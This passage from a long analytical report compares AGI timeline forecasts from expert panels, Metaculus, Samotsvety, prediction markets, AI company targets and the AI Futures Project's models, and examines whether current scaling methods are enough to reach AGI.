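The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with 25% and 75% dates of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

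Multiplying each of the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 gives a more exact overall date than "between 2050 and 2065".

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance by then, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is 2057 or 2058 if the chance rises evenly between those years. The institute's summary gives only the median year for superforecasters. If their conditional chance rises at the same rate as the experts', their overall date is 2054 or 2055.

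This arithmetic treats the median answers as though one person had given them, which can produce the wrong date. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana is certain that AGI will come this century and gives it a 50% chance of coming by 2050. Ben gives an 80% chance that it comes this century and, if it does, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050. Cleo's answers to the same two questions are 50% and 30%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, the same as the real experts', and multiplying them gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the members' own overall chances are 50%, 72% and 15%, so the median is 50% and the panel's overall date is 2050, not 2057. With other answers, the calculated date could be too early instead of too late. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each panelist's two answers together before taking the median.

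The assumption of an even rise matters less. The probability the experts give takes eleven years to rise from 25% to 50% and fifteen to rise from 50% to 75%, so the rise is already slowing. It is probably somewhat faster just after 2050 than just before 2065, which would make the overall date slightly earlier.

The range from 2039 to 2065 is also easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues normally report the medians of the panelists' own 25th and 75th percentile answers, and they warn against reading the result as an ordinary confidence interval. It measures how unsure a typical panelist is and leaves out how much panelists disagree with one another. On a question about the share of American working hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, the typical expert's range was 9% to 28%, but pooling all the experts' distributions widened it to 7.3% to 34.6%. Across the first three surveys, disagreement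 between experts made up 51% of the total variation. If the AGI answers follow the same pattern, the experts as a group are much less sure of the date than the range from 2039 to 2065 suggests.

The date also depends on which of the institute's two wordings panelists had in mind. Those thinking of "the top human performance" would presumably give a later year than those thinking of the 90th-percentile professional.

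### The dispute over the scenario question

The panel's most criticised question comes from its first survey, in summer 2025. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at that point as the best match for what had happened.

One complaint is that even the slow scenario contains a great deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and plan and book a family's holiday. Some modern homes have a robot that makes coffee and loads the dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no scenario to choose that matched their view. Calling this much progress "slow" may also have influenced people's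 choices by suggesting that it is the least a reasonable person could expect.

The institute's defenders point out that panelists had to pick the best match, so a vote for "slow" also covers anything slower. They add that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The programming part of that scenario has held up well. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, reported in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model managed software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. The slow scenario requires AI to complete eight-hour jobs, but only half of them. METR tested only software tasks, so its results are not evidence about the scenario's robots. Offering panelists a fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have avoided most of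 the argument.

The other complaint is more serious because it concerns what the answers mean. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But an expected share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

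Suppose a panelist sees a 40% chance that AI advances quickly, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does and 5% if it doesn't. This panelist should predict a share of 27%, although the chance of a majority for "rapid" is 40%. Another panelist might be sure that exactly 23% will choose "rapid", and so see no chance of a majority. The two interpretations give the same number only if everyone on the panel will vote the same way in 2030.

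One of the paper's authors at first defended the reporting. Asking people to predict their colleagues' verdict makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question that has no outside answer, and earlier research supports the technique. That is a decent reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute eventually agreed. Comments under its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, say that it revised both the paper and the post, and credit the blogger titotal with fully explaining the error. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

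The AGI question does not share this flaw, because panelists directly estimate the probability that agreement will pass 50%. They are still forecasting opinion, however. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. Such a delay is easy to imagine after the arguments over GPT-6 Astra.

### Metaculus

According to The Decoder, Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a consensus forecast, and its scoring encourages them to update their answers when something changes. For a question about AGI, forecasters could wait years to receive most of their points.

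*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020, is the easier of the site's two AGI questions. The harder one is about the first general AI system. The medians for both have moved as follows.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
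| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median date for the easier milestone moved ten months later, then almost a year earlier. The median for the harder one moved eight months earlier, then about another two years earlier. The forecasts in the last row came after the release of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era", which probably explains much of the latest change, though the medians alone can't prove it. Some individual forecasters had changed direction earlier. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and pulled them forward in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

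Forecasters now consider a long wait much less likely. On the harder question, the late end of their forecast has moved earlier by even more than the median. In October 2025, they gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive after June 2045. A year later, Metaculus showed the same chance of it arriving after October 2036.

On 26 October 2026, forecasters on the easier question gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 23 September 2026, a date more than a month in the past. Many of them presumably think that an existing system, perhaps Astra, already meets the conditions but that nobody has demonstrated it yet. Some of that 25% may also come from old forecasts that people never updated. The community has been too early on this question at least once before. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 when that was still in the future, and noted that it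 was about 25 years earlier than the community's forecast in early 2020.

### Samotsvety and the prediction markets

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. Its most recent published AGI forecast seems to be Samotsvety (2023), made at a meeting in January of that year, before OpenAI released GPT-4. On average, eight members gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

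The group's eight individual dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. The median is 2038, and six of the eight dates are 2039 or earlier, but the two latest raise the published average to 2041. The group also combined its probabilities using a method many forecasters prefer, which converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the eighth root. The results were almost the same, at 30%, 63% and 82%.

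Samotsvety had previously given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. A straight line between its new figures for 2030 and 2050, published a few months later, gives about 52% by the same date. The group described its earlier estimates as only "a bit lower", which understates the change. Its members attribute the change to more time spent thinking about the question, experience with the latest systems and signs of new investment. Several also relied less on general rules for how often new technologies arrive and started to think through AI progress year by year. They warn that forecasters who find AI interesting may have been more likely to join the exercise.

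Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and compare it with someone who knows more than 95% of people and can consult experts. A reader's comment on the forum version, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, objects that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass the test but cost too much to replace anyone. Samotsvety had anticipated the first problem and told its members to follow the spirit of the definition. This probably made the forecasts more sensible, but the eight forecasters may have been predicting slightly different things.

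In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar, a price of 44 cents implies a chance of about 44%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by betting against it, and their bets move the price. In April 2026, prices on Solflare's trading page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

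The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, so the April prices, though often read as odds on AGI, depend as much on the company's future publicity as on its future products. A company could announce AGI for a system that no panel would accept, or keep quiet about one that every panel would. Greg Brockman's statement of personal belief in September 2026 was probably not an announcement by OpenAI, but a slightly bolder press release might have triggered the payout without any change in the technology.

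On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a copy of the harder Metaculus question gave an expected date of 2036 in April 2026. That is a few years later than the Metaculus dates, but the two groups may not disagree, because Manifold's figure is a mean and the Metaculus dates are medians. A small chance that AGI takes until the 2080s moves a mean years later but barely affects a median.

### Why the superforecasters are nearer to the experts

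The superforecasters on LEAP expect AGI three years earlier than its experts do, but much later than Metaculus forecasters do. The gap with Metaculus is partly due to timing, because the panel answered before Astra and the newest Metaculus figures came after it. But in July 2026, also before Astra, the harder Metaculus question stood at October 2032. The comparable LEAP figure is the superforecasters' overall date of about 2054, because Metaculus includes the probability its forecasters put on dates beyond 2100. That leaves a gap of more than twenty years between two groups that both have some claim to forecasting skill.

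Superforecasters have tended to expect slower AI progress than experts, though the gap may be narrowing. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* combined forecasts from a 2022 tournament with Cotra's model of computing power, which gave 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. In LEAP's early surveys, superforecasters also expected slightly less progress than experts. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five kinds of expert it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years.

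The agreement between the two groups in LEAP would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately. The institute publishes each survey's results, so panelists can see what the others think before they answer again. The panel itself will settle some of the questions, which gives panelists another reason to consider the others' opinions.

Sarma and colleagues suspect that narrow targets produce early dates, and Metaculus's narrower target probably explains much of the gap between its date and LEAP's. Developers could aim directly at Metaculus's fixed set of demonstrations, whereas LEAP's AGI also has to do desk jobs that no developer has thought about. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date than LEAP's, 2042, for HLMI, which is a harder target than LEAP's AGI. Who answers must matter too. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions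 to spend time on, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in a question about its date than people who don't.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. When the institute asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the superforecasters' median was 2028, two years before the experts'. But they expect it to take nearly twenty more years before most of the panel agrees that AI can do the rest of the work people do at a desk.

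## What AI company leaders and modellers say about timing

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about twenty years before the median dates that LEAP's experts and superforecasters give for AGI. The target and the forecasts could both be right, because an AI that can do AI research might still be unable to do most desk jobs. But many people who build AI or model its progress think an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that can do those jobs too, so their forecasts focus on when companies will be able to automate programming, and then research.

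### What the companies have announced

OpenAI had first aimed for an easier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

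OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, so unlike a forecast, it has no probability attached. OpenAI also says it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which in turn develops better AI. The company could miss the date because the technology isn't ready or because it decides to wait.

According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents working without human help finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They completed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing software that runs finished models. Agents that fail on two out of three longer tasks can't replace a researcher,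 but success rates for both task lengths at least doubled in seven months, and OpenAI has until March 2028 to raise them further.

Google's leaders have described a similar process but gave no year for AGI in the remarks reported. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog post and so a weak source, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models, and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, Anthropic says it will soon reach the point where AI doubles its pace of progress.

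According to 80,000 Hours, AI company leaders expect AGI in two to five years. As of January 2025, it said they saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, but warned that their definition of AGI was unclear. Because of this, when Sam Altman said in 2026 that AGI was "sort of" here, it was hard to tell whether the early predictions had come true.

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a forecast as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, by November 2027, if nobody slows development down. That date is four months before OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher.

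### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project explains its forecast in far more detail than the companies do. It estimates how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder, and when AI will be that capable.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead measure capability by "effective compute", the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the computation, a company that adopts it and trains on the same chips as before doubles its effective compute. They also convert effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI systems. In August 2026 they estimated that the best system scored 161 points and that the top score was rising by 15 points a year.

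An "anchor" then fixes the level needed for an automated coder. Suppose that level is 20 points above the best current system. At 15 points a year, AI would reach it in 16 months, in December 2027. This example assumes steady growth. The real model projects computing power, the number of human researchers and algorithmic progress, and it lets AI speed up the research as it gets better. Running the model many times with different assumptions produces a spread of dates.

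The model originally had one anchor, METR's time horizon. In August, Lifland and colleagues added revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies). They prefer uplift, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. (The method subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help.) Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates.

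| Uplift in August 2026 | Months per doubling | Uplift needed | Doublings | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 2.7 | May 2027 |

The requirement of 32 is the median from the full model, and it changes the date by only four months. The present uplift matters much more. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they do so by a constant factor, the doubling time is still right, but the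 figure of 4 is too high.

For the revenue anchor, the modellers guess how much the leading AI developer would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They convert that guess into a level of capability using the trend so far, in which revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and the modellers can adjust for these factors only by judgement.

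Kokotajlo found it striking that the three anchors gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three anchors, and all three dates depend on the same projections of computing power and research. The team admits it may have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted its existing views, though Kokotajlo says he did not work out the results in advance.

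The forecasters also adjusted the model's results by hand before publishing their dates. Lifland moves his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a somewhat stronger milestone, which he moved to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier by only one month, partly because progress was running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario. That pace implies an automated coder in mid-2027.

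### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes successfully half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for the Mythos preview, but said that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure values above 16 hours. An extrapolation from this estimate therefore starts at the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

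If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. A horizon of three working years would take another 1.6 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data, from 2019 to 2025, while more recent estimates are closer to four months.

| Horizon required | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
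|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months: August 2028 | 49 months: May 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 34 months: February 2029 | 60 months: April 2031 |

The dates, counted from April 2026, all start from the same measurement but differ by up to 32 months, because they depend mostly on the chosen requirement and doubling time.

Kokotajlo changed both in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that he cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of new measurements, and his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change to the requirement was a judgement about what one model's performance meant. In the simple calculation above, the two changes bring the automated coder forward by 19 months. His published median moved by about a year and a half.

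His requirement is also stricter than the table suggests, because it refers to the 80% horizon, which was only about three hours for the Mythos preview. From there, one working year is 9.4 doublings away, or 38 months at four months each, which gives mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was mid-2028. A date earlier than mid-2029 is only possible if the doublings speed up. He and his colleagues expect them to, but acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how much.

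*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow from 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026 to a working year in May 2028, after 5.6 doublings over 20 months. So far, this faster trend has held up better than the doubling every six or seven months that the newsletter Understanding AI assumed when it expected week-long tasks only in 2027.

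METR's long tasks also have weaknesses. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

The November update adds tasks that require judgement, and AI did much worse on them. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters more for an automated researcher, which has to decide what is worth trying, than for an automated coder, whose work a computer can often check.

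Naam goes further and argues that METR's horizon is a bad guide even to ordinary research tasks. Using data from inside the companies, he calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks only if they take about nine minutes or less at Google and 16 minutes or less at OpenAI. By his figures, estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

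A constant gap would make little difference to the forecasts, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and at four months each, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and it is wrong to apply a four-month doubling time to real research. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, particularly as the 80% figure is sensitive to failures on short tasks, some of which may be due to unclear instructions. Naam adjusts for this, but he has to estimate by how much. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of roughly two or three hours.

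### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their median forecasts several times since they began work on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published it, but the team kept the original date because he still considered 2027 the most likely year.

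| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | |
| Early 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
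| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The project defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human research team with no AI. The rows for different milestones are not directly comparable, but an automated coder should come before an intelligence explosion, so Kokotajlo's move to late 2029 was a real delay. Within eight months, he then moved his forecast for the automated coder about two years earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but shifts this large suggest that any one of these medians is a poor guide to the forecaster's view a year later.

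The change in November followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was quite uncertain about that estimate. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

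In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) take METR's report to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

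They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
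| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The earliest date is probably the least trustworthy. It comes from a small minority of the model's runs, which the modellers thought very unlikely in August. When events are this unlikely under a model, its other assumptions may be wrong too, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about what went wrong. The other methods partly avoid this problem, but several depend on figures from Anthropic.

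METR's finding is also difficult to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The index METR relied on covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR adds that the speed-up could instead grow as AI takes over more of the research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with METR's 80%.

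The evidence on research taste is mixed as well. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research decisions that a computer could check. METR's staff, who had to judge the new evaluations themselves, found none of the AI's ideas useful. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that skill at decisions a computer can check carries over to decisions that people have to judge, or that AI will soon acquire that second skill.

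Outside the project, the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He agrees that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates, but worries that some people are now overreacting. He thinks the companies' statements already justified much of the shift months before METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that the released models alone could be read as one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. Company staff may therefore have had good reasons they couldn't share for predicting early dates, but outsiders have to take the most important evidence on trust.

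### Later dates

Some people who work on AI safety expect AGI later than this. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

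This group's forecasts probably skew early, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to work on its dangers. But the definition includes a lot of manual work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The group also answered nine months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some have presumably changed their minds since.

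Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a much longer wait. Patel (2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040 in the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil's median is close to the 2042 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' newest survey, even though he works at a leading AI company.

Much of the gap between the two men comes from disagreement over whether AI that can do AI research would make very rapid progress even with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo thinks it probably would. Erdil finds the evidence insufficient and puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, compared with more than 50% for Kokotajlo. According to Patel, they agree that this is not a huge difference in probability. But it has a large effect on their medians, because only Kokotajlo's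 estimate is above 50%. Without such rapid progress, full automation has to wait for more chips, more data and better robots.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will have fully automated their own research by then.

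## Whether present methods are enough to reach AGI

People who expect AGI within a few years usually argue from trends. AI has improved steadily for years, and if it goes on improving at the same pace, it will soon do what skilled people do. The argument has four premises:

1. Measured ability has risen steadily.
2. The inputs to progress (computing power, data, money and electricity) will keep growing for long enough.
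3. The tasks that researchers measure are a fair sample of the work people do in real occupations.
4. Present methods lack no essential ability.

Rejecting any one of these is enough to push a forecast of AGI back by years or decades, and the best-known sceptics reject different ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, leaves the question open. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They published the report in February 2026, nine months before METR reported such a speed-up at Anthropic.

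### Whether ability has risen steadily

Few critics deny that scores have risen, and not only in programming. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 grades from experienced workers on how well 41 AI models did text-based tasks from the workers' own line of work. The team, based at the research group MIT FutureTech, took over 6,000 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

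The same data can make progress look fast or slow. In a study by Mertens and colleagues, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates, but the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures are correct, because long tasks in the study were hardly more difficult than short ones. Doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, so the success rate rose by about two points every 2.7 months, or roughly nine points a year. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

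### Whether the inputs can keep growing

AI companies have made steady gains by using far more computing power. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much as the last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this way of making progress is close to its limit.

Companies can use computing power in three ways. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever worked. At inference, when somebody uses the model, it can reason for longer before answering. Ord thinks gains from pre-training have stalled, though Bengio and colleagues say more pre-training still improves models. Ord compares RL and inference using charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics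 competition for American school students, letting a model reason about 100 times longer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Increasing RL training 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training.

Companies have so far been able to scale up reinforcement learning (RL) without using much more computing power overall, because they started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much computing power as pre-training, ten times more RL adds only about 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much as pre-training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculates that an improvement as large as one GPT generation would then need a million times more computing power, or five years of the world's electricity. The smaller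 steps below follow from his figures.

| Increase in RL training after Grok 4 | Same gain as reasoning for | World electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times as long | Under half an hour's supply |
| 100 times | 10 times as long | About 4 hours' supply |
| 10,000 times | 100 times as long | About 18 days' supply |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times as long (about one GPT generation) | 5 years' supply |

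(The last column assumes that chips don't improve and that the cost of the whole run rises in proportion to RL.) The next hundredfold increase would use four hours of the world's electricity supply, which is a great deal for one model but possible. Chips might be harder to find. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 of them, so a hundredfold increase would take 20 million if the training run lasted as long. Physical limits rule out another millionfold increase for the foreseeable future. Ord thinks companies had already made an increase of about that size by November 2025.

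A plausible cause of the low return on RL is that it gives models little feedback. A model in pre-training gets feedback on every word it predicts, whereas a model in RL may work through a long problem and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

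Ord said in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He explained in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that companies could still afford perhaps two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, and that new computing power was about to come into use. After that, he thought scaling might matter about half as much, unless somebody found a new way to use it. Progress in 2026 therefore doesn't count against his forecast, which will be tested in the next year or two.

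*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a way to estimate the delay. It assumes that if growth in computing power halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too, and it uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months until January 2028 and every eight months after that, starting from METR's results for the Mythos preview, the 50% horizon would reach one working year about seven months later than it would without the slowdown. The 80% horizon would be delayed by more than sixteen months because it is shorter now, so more of its growth would come after the slowdown begins. Both delays are small compared with the decades between the forecasts.

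Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, disputes both the cost of long reasoning and the 10,000-fold figure. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also points out that Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts without numbers on the computing axis. It adds that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope for RL, and doubling it would cut the 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold. However, the evidence for better algorithms comes from much smaller training runs, and Epoch AI concedes that the cheap models behind falling prices tend to be brittle and may look better on benchmarks than they are.

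METR found that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This supports Epoch AI's side, because algorithms and AI's help with research must have contributed a lot. If they can keep doing so, slower growth in computing power need not slow AI as much as Ord fears. He has made a good case that one source of progress is running out, but a much weaker case for when progress as a whole will slow.

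Money for more computing power could also run short. OpenAI argues that better models bring in revenue, which pays for the next round of computing power. That requires customers to adopt the models fast enough, and many will adopt them only if AI can handle their actual work.

### Whether the tests resemble jobs

The MIT FutureTech study is the broadest attempt to measure AI on ordinary work. Workers graded each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits.

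| Quality without edits | Success rate across all models tested | Projection for the best models by 2030 |
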